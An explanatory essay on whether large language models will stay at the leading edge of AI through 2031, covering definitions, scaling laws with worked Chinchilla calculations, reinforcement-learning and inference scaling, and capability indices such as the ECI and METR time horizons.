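# Will large language models stay at the leading edge of AI research over the next few years?

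## What is being forecast, and what counts as a large language model?

The forecast is that for the next three to five years the most capable general-purpose AI systems will be large language models, and that scaling those models up will remain the main source of progress. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text, and now often from images, sound and code too, by predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. The forecast period starts at the end of 2026 and ends between late 2029 and late 2031.

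### How developers build a language model

Software first cuts text into tokens, usually words or parts of words, from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps a hundred thousand. The network then uses the tokens so far to assign every entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", a decent model puts most of the probability on "Paris". In training, the penalty at each position is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If p was 0.6, the penalty is about 0.5, and if p was 0.01, it is about 4.6. An optimization procedure slightly changes the network's adjustable numbers, called parameters, in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. To write, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs again on the longer text.

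Most current models do this with a transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer is a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first part, attention, computes weights over the earlier tokens for each position and blends in information from them in proportion. In "the suitcase would not close because it was too full", attention lets the network add information from "suitcase" at the position of "it". The second part is a small network that works on each position separately. During training, the transformer can process all positions in parallel, which suits modern chips very well. But because attention relates every token to every earlier one, the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. Many attempts to replace the transformer aim to avoid this growth.

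This training is called pretraining, and on its own it produces a model that continues text. Given a question, such a model may respond with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. So developers train it further, first on example answers and people's ratings of its replies, and then with reinforcement learning (RL), or training by trial and reward. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1 by giving an existing model hard problems and, when it solved one, training it to do more of whatever it had done. Models that learn this way to write out long intermediate steps before answering are called reasoning models. Their answers improve with more inference-time compute, the computation they use while working on a task.

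Finally, a model can use tools. Software around the model scans its output for commands, such as a web search or a piece of code, runs them, and adds the results to the text the model is reading. A system that does this in a loop is called an agent.

Improvements increasingly come from these later stages, after pretraining, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026 as described in Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*. This raises the question of how much of this work developers can add before "language model" is no longer the right name.

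The usual definitions do little to settle what counts as an LLM. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of LLMs across academic fields, describes them as estimating the next token, "typically" with a transformer, which leaves open whether anything else qualifies. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, give three more useful criteria. An LLM models text and can generate it. It has been pretrained on a large scale, for which they propose a threshold of a billion tokens, though they admit that any threshold is arbitrary. And people use it for transfer learning, meaning that what it learned in pretraining carries over to other tasks. None of these criteria requires a transformer. A table of word-sequence counts from Google Books qualifies, and so does a model that takes in images, as long as it outputs text. This seems like the right way to define the term, because it treats a model's training data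 and its architecture as separate questions.

### Three claims in one forecast

People who say "LLMs will stay on top" are usually asserting several things at once:

1. The architecture claim: the best language models will still be transformers or close relatives.
2. The language-model claim: the most capable general AI systems will still have at their core a model pretrained to predict tokens, whatever its architecture.
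3. The scaling claim: most progress will still come from scaling such models, by adding parameters, data or computation with the method largely unchanged, and not from a new method.

Any of these claims can fail while the others hold. For example, if the laboratories replaced attention with a kind of layer that needs less compute, the architecture claim would fail, but the new models would still learn from text by predicting tokens and still improve with size.

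The scaling claim can also fail without being noticed, and arguably it already has once. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay, lists chain of thought and inference-time compute (2024) alongside the transformer (2017) among the landmark discoveries that led to modern LLMs. Someone who predicted in 2023 that all further progress would come from bigger pretraining runs would have missed the 2024 discovery, though they would have been right that the leading models would be transformers pretrained on tokens. Laboratories then scaled up the new method, so people who expect progress from scaling and people who expect it from new ideas can both cite the episode as support. For a forecast made now, the least bad rule is to count more of anything already in use at the end of 2026, including reinforcement learning, as scaling.

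The language-model claim is less likely to fail alone. It could fail while the scaling claim held if LLMs improved through scale for four years and another kind of system narrowly overtook them in the fifth. The best language models would still be transformers, and most of the period's progress would have come from scaling them. That is possible, if a bit contrived. More likely, whatever overtakes LLMs will be a new method whose success also makes the scaling claim false.

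The forecast would also be half true if scaling stalled, nothing replaced it, and LLMs kept leading a field that had mostly stopped advancing.

### What would count as leading

The most direct measure of the leading edge is which system tops tests of general capability. A program that only plays Go can beat every language model at Go, but that doesn't affect the forecast because the skill is so narrow. Picking the winner can also require judgment. *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027*, a question on Manifold, where users bet play money, leaves the choice to its creator's sole discretion, based on benchmark performance, personal experience and task generality. Results can also depend on test conditions. Rogers and Luccioni note that GPT-3, given only a handful of examples, averaged 71.8 on a set of language tests called SuperGLUE, while RoBERTa, an older and far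 smaller model, scored 84.6 after training on the specific tasks. They add that test questions often leak into training data, which can inflate scores.

A second measure is the money and computation devoted to language models, though it is slow to reflect change. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), lists the existing approach's head start in capital and expertise among the reasons to expect it to last. That head start could also keep spending on language models high for some time after something better existed.

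Another indicator is what researchers choose to work on. Raffel, in *A New Alchemy*, asks whether language-model development has become a subfield of its own, and points to its new teaching materials as a sign of maturity. But what researchers work on now can be a poor guide to what comes next. In *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research*, a white paper for the Computing Community Consortium, Jensen, Danks and colleagues (2025) explain that people working within a dominant approach rarely see its successor coming, because the approach's champions advertise what it can do and everyone else is busy exploiting it. They add that the successor often looks obvious only afterwards.

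When the measures disagree, test results should take priority, because the forecast is about the most capable systems. Spending and research effort are better read as hints about test results over the next few years.

### Systems that half fit

If people disagree about whether the forecast came true, the dispute will probably be over systems that combine large language models with other methods. Several kinds already exist, and it would help to decide how to count them before one takes the lead.

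A hybrid architecture keeps some attention layers and replaces the rest with state-space layers, which carry forward a fixed-size running summary instead of drawing on every earlier token directly. It still learns from tokens and benefits from scale, so only the architecture claim is at risk. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* counts a hybrid as a transformer only if attention does more than half of the mixing of information between tokens, measured by parameter count in the relevant layers. A model with one attention layer in eight would almost certainly fail this test. If outsiders cannot tell, the market goes by how the developer describes the model. Leading laboratories publish little about their designs, so the outcome may depend on the developer's marketing. A trader raised the same worry about hybrids on Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, which copies a wager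 between the researchers Sasha Rush and Jonathan Frankle.

A text model that generates by diffusion starts from a block of blank or scrambled tokens and fills in the whole block over several passes, rather than writing left to right. The network can be a transformer, in which case the architecture claim still holds. The language-model claim also seems to hold, because the model still learns from text by guessing missing pieces. Rogers and Luccioni treat left-to-right prediction as a special case of filling in hidden tokens, which seems correct. The claim fails on a strict reading that requires the model to predict the *next* token. The scaling claim is in doubt only if the switch to diffusion accounts for most of the gain in ability, rather than reducing the computation needed for the same ability.

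Robot controllers are easier to classify. Developers commonly take a model pretrained on text and images and train it further to output motor commands. If it outputs only motor commands, it is no longer an LLM by the tests above, because it doesn't produce text, but it still has an LLM at its core, so it doesn't contradict any of the three claims. That would change if most of its ability came from practice in the physical world and a developer could drop the language pretraining without much loss.

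Both sides will claim a theorem prover that contains a language model. The language model suggests proof steps, a search program explores them, and a checker that follows fixed logical rules accepts or rejects the result. Jensen and colleagues list the combination of neural networks with symbolic reasoning among six candidates for the next era of AI research, so a skeptic can call this prover a successor to LLMs. An LLM enthusiast will call it a language model with a tool. Manifold judges a system of several models by whichever does most of the reasoning and planning. That rule is reasonable but hard to apply here, because the search depends on good suggestions, which are unreliable without the checker. A prover that only proves theorems does not lead on general capability, so it doesn't challenge the claim that LLMs lead. If the same design took the general lead, that claim would still hold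 as long as the language model was generating the ideas. Running more search would count as scaling.

A world model would be a clear break from language models. It predicts how an environment will change, usually in response to an action, so that it can plan. Suppose one learns mainly from video, does the planning, and uses a language model only to take requests and report back. By the rule about reasoning and planning, this system is not a language model. If it led the field, the language-model claim would be false, and the scaling claim very likely would be too. The architecture claim would be unaffected, since it concerns only which design the best *language* models use. A system should count as a language model only if it learned from a very large body of text and could not do without it. Predicting tokens is not enough, because engineers can cut video into tokens too.

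*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* would probably count even this world model as part of the "current paradigm". It defines that paradigm as scaling up computation and data, using them through learning and search, and finding algorithmic innovations that use them more efficiently. This definition covers game-playing systems as well as GPT-3, so the paper's confidence that the paradigm will continue to 2030 does not extend to LLMs in particular.

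### Who has relied on the forecast

This question matters most to AI safety researchers, because they have to decide now which systems to study. Paul Christiano made the classic argument in November 2016, before the transformer existed. He considered the possibility that people would build "prosaic" AGI, an artificial general intelligence that can replicate human behavior but is built without qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. He argued that researchers could start working on the safety of such a system right away, since they knew roughly what it would look like.

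The argument does not require prosaic AGI to be likely. Christiano put the chance at more than 10%. He added that safety work matters more if powerful AI comes soon, and that the sooner it comes, the more likely it is to use existing methods. He also argued that even if every possible design needed a completely different safety approach, knowing the right design in advance would speed up the work by a factor of at most 1/p, where p is the probability of the likeliest design. If p is one in four, waiting to learn the design would make the work at most four times faster. He guessed that such a system would learn by reinforcement learning, and his worked example was an automated profit-maximizing company. Language models had no special place in his argument, which concerned known methods in general. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute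 in the same year, described a similar agenda, conditional on future systems resembling present-day machine learning.

Later work depends more on the specifics of LLMs. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* lists 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions about LLMs, only some of which would carry over to a different kind of system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says that if progress stalls, much of its research would lose its relevance, but much of the danger would also disappear. If a new paradigm takes over, many of its plans would no longer apply and the approach would have to be rethought from the ground up.

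Research funders face the same choice. Jensen and colleagues want governments to keep funding alternatives, and worry that policymakers have accepted the idea that "AI is done, except for the scaling."

### Leading is not the same as reaching human level

None of the three claims implies that language models will ever match human intelligence. In March 2025, Carlini described two outcomes that would not surprise him over the next three to five years, and language models stay in front in both. They might come to do most economically useful cognitive work better than human experts, or they might only get cheaper and somewhat better.

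Even if LLMs can never become AGI, it doesn't follow that something else is about to take the lead, or that AGI is far off. Astral Codex Ten accepts the skeptics' premise for the sake of argument and estimates how long a replacement would take using Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that something which has lasted *t* years has a *t*/(*t* + *s*) chance of lasting *s* more. LLMs had been around for nine years, so the chance of an equally large advance within three years is 1 − 9/12, or 25%. The same formula gives about 36% within five. The rule is very crude, and a new idea doesn't take the lead as soon as someone has it. The essay argues more convincingly that laboratories have little reason to risk a big training run on anything else while LLMs still improve with scale.

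Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, gives very different answers to the two questions. In *Foom & Doom 1* he estimates that probably more than 95% of people in AI safety and governance think LLMs are on a smooth path to superintelligence. He thinks LLMs will not get there, "not soon, not ever". But he expects them to become better, cheaper and far more widespread in the meantime, because the approach he has in mind would look unimpressive until perhaps two years before superintelligence, or much less. If he is right, LLMs could lead on every test and receive nearly all the funding until shortly before they become irrelevant.

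## How does scaling make language models better, and is it still working?

Developers scale language models because a model's prediction errors shrink in a regular way as they add parameters, data and computation. This lets a company estimate how accurate a large model will be at prediction before paying to train it. Since 2024, developers have also scaled up reinforcement learning and the length of a model's reasoning. These methods improve performance at different rates, and their costs fall at different stages of training and use.

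### The first scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They measured each model's loss, the average −log p penalty on text it had not trained on. The loss followed a power law, meaning that multiplying the size of the model by a given factor always reduced the loss by the same proportion. Doubling the parameters cut it by about 5% as long as there was enough data. Using ten times the computation efficiently cut it by about 11%. Varying the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent. Results like this helped persuade people that size matters more than clever design.

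Kaplan and colleagues also recommended that a developer with ten times the computation make the model 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Several companies then trained models with 175 to 530 billion parameters on roughly 300 billion tokens each.

The advice was wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which gradually shrinks the adjustments to a model's parameters during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look less effective than they could be.

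Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training it took about as much computation as training Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, more than 7 points above Gopher, and it took much less computation to run.

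### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues summarized their results in a formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be certain which word a writer will choose next. A/N^α is the extra loss from limited model size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training text. The exponents α and β determine how fast these terms shrink, while A and B set their starting sizes. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

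For Chinchilla, N is 70 billion and D is 1.4 trillion. The size term comes to 0.083 and the data term to 0.163, so the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.937.

Suppose a developer has ten times the computation. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so the developer can grow N and D equally by multiplying each by the square root of ten, about 3.16. That gives 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The size term falls to 0.056 and the data term to 0.118, which brings the total loss to about 1.865, a reduction of 0.072, or less than 4%. Another factor of ten would reduce it by only 0.051.

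*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) corrected these constants by refitting the formula to 240 of the data points, recovered from a graph in the original paper. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The original fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the errors worse. With the corrected values, the predicted loss for Chinchilla is 1.974, and ten times the computation lowers it to 1.921. They also imply an ideal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which Chinchilla used. The original constants implied about 70, which contradicted the results of the other two methods in the original paper.

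Researchers still disagree about the floor, E. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) gives fits to 217 of the smaller Chinchilla runs in which E is 1.89 or 1.91, depending on whether the software fits the loss or its logarithm. That difference is large when only 0.1 or 0.2 of loss is left to remove, and it makes the formula a poor guide to how far pretraining can ultimately go. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating any scaling law as a local empirical model, since the slope can change from one range to another. Fitting the formula this way is still common practice, according to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026).

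The best ratio of tokens to parameters also depends on the model's purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter minimizes only the loss for a fixed training budget. A company that expects to serve millions of users may prefer to train a smaller model for longer, because each answer then costs less.

### Why a small fall in loss can matter

A 4% reduction in loss from ten times the computation can reflect a large gain in ability, because loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are either easy or close to guesswork. Suppose a passage of 100 tokens contains one that takes real ability to predict, such as the answer to an arithmetic problem. If a better model raises the probability of that token from 5% to 90% and leaves the others unchanged, the average loss falls by only 0.029.

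The same 0.029 could also come from slightly better guesses about punctuation and word choice across the whole passage, with no new ability. So nobody can tell from the formula which tasks will improve. A developer can predict the loss of a model ten times larger quite well and still not know whether that model will be able to debug a program.

Small differences in accuracy on each step can make a large difference to success on long tasks. If a task takes 50 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed about once in 200 tries. At 99% per step, it will succeed about 60% of the time.

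For example, the formula with its original constants gives Gopher a loss of 1.993, only 0.056 above Chinchilla's, yet Chinchilla scored more than 7 points higher on MMLU. The difference in predicted loss may not explain the whole gap, because DeepMind also used a slightly different optimizer and mix of data for Chinchilla.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning gives developers a more direct way to improve the abilities they care about. They start with a pretrained model and a collection of problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics, or code that has to pass a set of tests. The training then goes roughly like this:

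1. The model writes several attempts at each problem, say 16.
2. The program scores each attempt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training software subtracts the average score for that problem. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25.
4. The software adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the right attempts more likely and the tokens in the wrong attempts less likely.

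If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every result in the third step is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time, and they need harder ones as the model improves.

Feedback also arrives slowly in reinforcement learning. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* (2025) that a model may take thousands of steps to reach a solution, and in the simplest version of the method it learns nothing until then. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token.

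For years there was no public equivalent of the Chinchilla formula for this kind of training. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, set out to find one, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). They did most of their experiments on a model with 8 billion parameters, trained it on mathematics problems, and tested it on 1,000 similar problems that they had held back. They fitted an S-shaped curve, here with different letters from theirs to avoid confusion with the formula above:

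R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

R is the share of attempts that are right after using computation C on reinforcement learning. R₀ is the share at the start, R_max is the ceiling, C_mid is the computation needed to get half of the possible gain, and s is how steeply the curve rises. In one of their comparisons, s was about 2. At that value, using three times C_mid gets 90% of the possible gain and using ten times C_mid gets 99%, so more of the same training would then add almost nothing.

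The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, and the next 50,000 followed it closely. They also found that methods have different ceilings, and that a method that looks better in a small experiment can do worse in a large one. Some of the improvements were mundane. For example, computing the model's final layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in one version of the training, though it made little difference to the same model once they had adopted all their other changes.

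The formula assumes a fixed model and fixed training data, so a ceiling applies only to the setup it was measured on, not to reinforcement learning in general. When Khatri and colleagues let the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, it learned more slowly at first but ended up performing better. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation. This suggests scaling up pretraining still helps even when most of the visible progress comes from reinforcement learning.

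The study leaves open whether practice on mathematics makes a model better at other kinds of work, such as running a business. It covers mostly mathematics, and its main test used problems of the same kind as the training set. Results also improved on AIME, a separate competition, but that tests mathematics too. Later work, such as *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), examines how best to spend the computation used to generate attempts.

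### Longer reasoning at inference time

The other new option is to have a trained model do more computation on each question. A transformer does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so it can do very little on a hard question if it has to answer immediately. If it first writes out intermediate steps, each new token can build on the earlier ones, and the model can detect a mistake and try another approach. A developer can also have the model answer many times and choose the best answer.

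Ordinary pretrained models get limited benefit from longer reasoning because they tend to ramble or get stuck. Reinforcement learning teaches them to use the extra length. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord describes an early example in which reinforcement learning modestly improved results at a fixed length of reasoning, but also let the model make good use of reasoning about 30 times as long, which improved results much more. He makes the wider case in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*.

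A company pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but it pays for reasoning every time someone asks a question. If a model has to write 30 times as many tokens to do better, each answer costs about 30 times as much.

### What the new gains cost

Ord estimated how much reinforcement learning it takes to match a given amount of extra reasoning. His main evidence is a pair of graphs of AIME scores that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. About 100 times more reasoning raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while about 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, getting from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take about 10,000 times the computation. He found a similar slope in OpenAI's graph for o3, the next major reasoning model, where a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning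 raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

Ord then compared this with pretraining, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more computation than the last. Other researchers had estimated that matching the gain from one such step takes around 1,000 times more reasoning, which by Ord's exchange rate would require about a million times more reinforcement learning.

Ord argues that reinforcement learning worked so well despite its inefficiency because companies started out spending almost nothing on it. If reinforcement learning adds 1% to the cost of pretraining, doing ten times as much raises the total from 1.01 to only 1.1 times the pretraining cost. Once the two costs are equal, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. Ord thought that other companies were close to it, and that one more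 tenfold increase might end the cheap gains from reinforcement learning. In the preprint version, *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, he concludes that most further gains from this approach will require models to write orders of magnitude more reasoning tokens.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by letting models use longer outputs. But it points out that Ord estimated slopes from a few points on graphs with no numbers on the horizontal axis, and that better training methods could change those slopes. In the comparison by Khatri and colleagues, for example, the best method improved more than twice as fast as a common alternative.

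Epoch AI also argues that the cost of reasoning falls over time. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025, but only 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell by only about a factor of three in those eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability generally falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, due to cheaper hardware as well as better algorithms and training.

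If the trend Epoch AI describes held for the hardest tasks, a user could buy 100 times as much reasoning for the same money after two or three years, which is the increase that took o1 from 20% to 80%. But the trend is least likely to hold for those tasks. Many of the savings come from training small models to imitate large ones, and Epoch AI warns that such models can be brittle and may do better on benchmarks than in real work.

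Some later evidence also goes against a simple version of Ord's prediction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well models operate a computer. Astra scored 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes. However, these are OpenAI's own figures, and less time doesn't necessarily mean less computation, since a company can run a more expensive model on more chips.

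### Why GPT-5 beat a larger model

OpenAI had already tried scaling up pretraining, the older approach, with GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025. The model used about ten times as much pretraining computation as GPT-4, according to the commentator tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*. No single cluster had enough chips, so OpenAI had to spread the training over several. The model was also expensive to use. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* lists its price as $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o.

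The result was disappointing. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet (*Where have the really big AI models gone?*). In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which did better than GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks. It had probably used less training computation than GPT-4.5, whereas every earlier numbered GPT model had used far more than the one before.

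This doesn't mean that pretraining had stopped working. tmychow estimated a trend from eight Llama 3 models that Meta had released within eight months, and found that GPT-4.5 did about as well as the trend predicted for its extra computation, or slightly better. But OpenAI could get a larger improvement by spending the money on new reasoning training instead. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that this training let developers get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining computation. In its illustration, a company that spent $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could match a model that had cost $200 million to pretrain.

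According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't give GPT-4.5 the same reasoning training mostly for lack of time. Each attempt at a problem costs more with a larger model, and developers need many experiments to get the training right. OpenAI was under pressure from Anthropic and had limited suitable training data, and it could have a good smaller model sooner.

Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. Developers had been increasing the computation for reasoning training about tenfold every four months, and they could not keep that up for much longer once it took up a large share of the budget. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more training computation than GPT-4.5. OpenAI rarely publishes the figures needed to check this, so outsiders mostly rely on estimates.

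Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on computation for research and development still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, based on press reports of the company's projections. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's computation in 2024 went to experiments rather than to training runs for released models. Companies use large amounts of computation to find better methods, which makes it hard to say how much progress comes from scale and how much from ideas.

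### Sutskever and the "age of research"

In December 2024, two months before GPT-4.5 came out, Sutskever said in a talk that pretraining as developers then practiced it would end. In November 2025 he told Patel that the field had been in an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and was now back in an age of research, "just with big computers".

Sutskever gave two main reasons. Training data is finite, so pretraining must eventually run out of it. He also thinks models generalize far worse than people do. He compared them to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. Another student practices for 100 hours and does nearly as well, and most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever suspects that companies make the problem worse by choosing reinforcement learning tasks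 that resemble the tests they want to do well on. He doubts that 100 times more scale would transform everything.

When people took Ilya Sutskever to be saying that scaling had ended, he clarified that existing methods would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary*, 2025). His view is compatible with language models leading for years. He also has an obvious interest in saying that new ideas are needed, since his company is betting on them and has less computation than its largest rivals.

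The large laboratories have their own interest in saying the opposite, because they are spending so much. In its safety plan, Google DeepMind expects the current approach, including improvements to algorithms, to continue through 2030. In OpenAI's discussion of the GPT-4.5 run, which Lockwood quotes, one speaker is already considering what the next tenfold increase would need, starting with training systems that keep running when parts fail. OpenAI and xAI reportedly each used about ten times more reinforcement learning from one generation to the next. Even Sutskever mentioned signs that Google had found a way to get more out of pretraining for Gemini.

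Most of this disagreement is about how far existing methods can ultimately go, and forecasting the next three to five years doesn't require settling that. If Sutskever is right about the missing ingredient but nobody finds it before 2031, the scaling claim could still come true.

### Did reasoning models confirm the scaling claim?

People who believe in scaling can point out that reinforcement learning is older than language models, and that Khatri and colleagues built their best method by combining existing techniques. Reinforcement learning worked because companies already had large pretrained models to apply it to, and larger models gained more from it. Once OpenAI had shown that it worked, the next steps were to scale it up tenfold, and then tenfold again. On this view, developers moved their computation to where it would help most, as they had when Hoffmann and colleagues recommended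 training smaller models on more data.

The other reading is that scaling pretraining was no longer enough. OpenAI scaled it by a factor of ten and got GPT-4.5. A company that had carried on like this would have fallen behind competitors with much smaller models, and it could not have worked out what to do instead from pretraining curves. Somebody had to discover that training on checkable problems would produce long, useful reasoning. Sutskever told Patel "I wouldn't even call it scaling" when discussing the computation now going into reinforcement learning, because he thinks the real question is whether there is a more productive way to use it.

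The second reading fits the events of 2024 and 2025 better. A tenfold saving in pretraining computation is as large as the whole increase from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and it came from a change of method. But the first reading explains why the change was so easy to absorb. The companies with the most computation and the best pretrained models were also best placed to use it. The change did not weaken the claim about language models.

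Scaling may bring smaller gains over the next few years, because the gain from reinforcement learning may have been partly a one-off. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning grew by a factor of about a million while at most doubling the total cost of training, and no company can repeat that now that it is a major expense. Further progress from known methods has to come from larger total budgets, cheaper reasoning, and steady improvements to the training itself. Those could easily be enough, but the first reasoning models came from a different source of growth.

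Sutskever expects developers to make more use of value functions, which estimate partway through an attempt whether it is going well, so that a model can learn before it reaches the end. He thinks this would make reinforcement learning more efficient but wouldn't make anything new possible, so it wouldn't count against the scaling claim. He also suggests looking for a way to make models generalize from a few examples as well as people do. If that produced most of the progress between now and 2031, the scaling claim would be false, even if the system that used it was still a large language model.

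## Do language models lead AI research in 2026?

Language models lead AI research in 2026 on all three measures set out earlier: tests of general capability, money, and what researchers choose to work on. No other kind of system is close on general capability. But specialized systems still beat language models at some scientific problems, and language models do much better on tests than in everyday work.

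### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single test can't track progress for long, because it stops telling models apart once the best ones get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this by combining scores from dozens of tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which resembles the one examiners use to compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope a for each test, so that the expected score is

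score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Suppose a test has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. A model with a capability of 140 should score about 12%, one at 150 should score 50%, and one at 160 about 88%. Going from 170 to 180 would raise the score only from 98.2% to 99.8%, so Epoch AI needs harder tests to compare models at that level. Two models that took different tests can still be placed on the same scale, as long as other models' scores link those tests.

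The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between models mean anything. These are some of the models that have held the record:

| Release | Model | Developer | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 126.2 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 130.0 |
| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.7 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 |
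| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 153.1 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.7 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.5 |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed in September. The two models at the top late in the year were Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

All of these are language models, as are the models just behind them. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 in July 2026, about four months after the record passed that level. The leading laboratories' many competitors are also building language models.

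Epoch AI finds that the record score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. GPT-4.5, the large model that disappointed OpenAI, scored 137.6. That was 11 points above GPT-4 but 5 points below o1, which OpenAI had released two months earlier.

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dates the speed-up to April 2024 and puts it at 90%. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration on four measures and found one on all but WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It warned against assuming that the result extends beyond programming and mathematics.

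Progress may have accelerated further since June, but the evidence is weak. A Globaia dashboard that uses Epoch AI's data puts the record at 174, which would be far above the earlier trend. But the dashboard also lists GPT-4 at 122 rather than 126, so its figures probably come from a different edition of the index.

### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures capability more concretely. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, and then has a model attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to how long the tasks take people. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

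Time horizons measure how long tasks take people, not models. A model with a two-hour horizon fails about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, though it may finish one in ten minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gave o3 a horizon of around 110 minutes and found that the record had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. More recent estimates are closer to four months. The ECI implies a similar rate. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both measures draw heavily on the same kinds of tasks.

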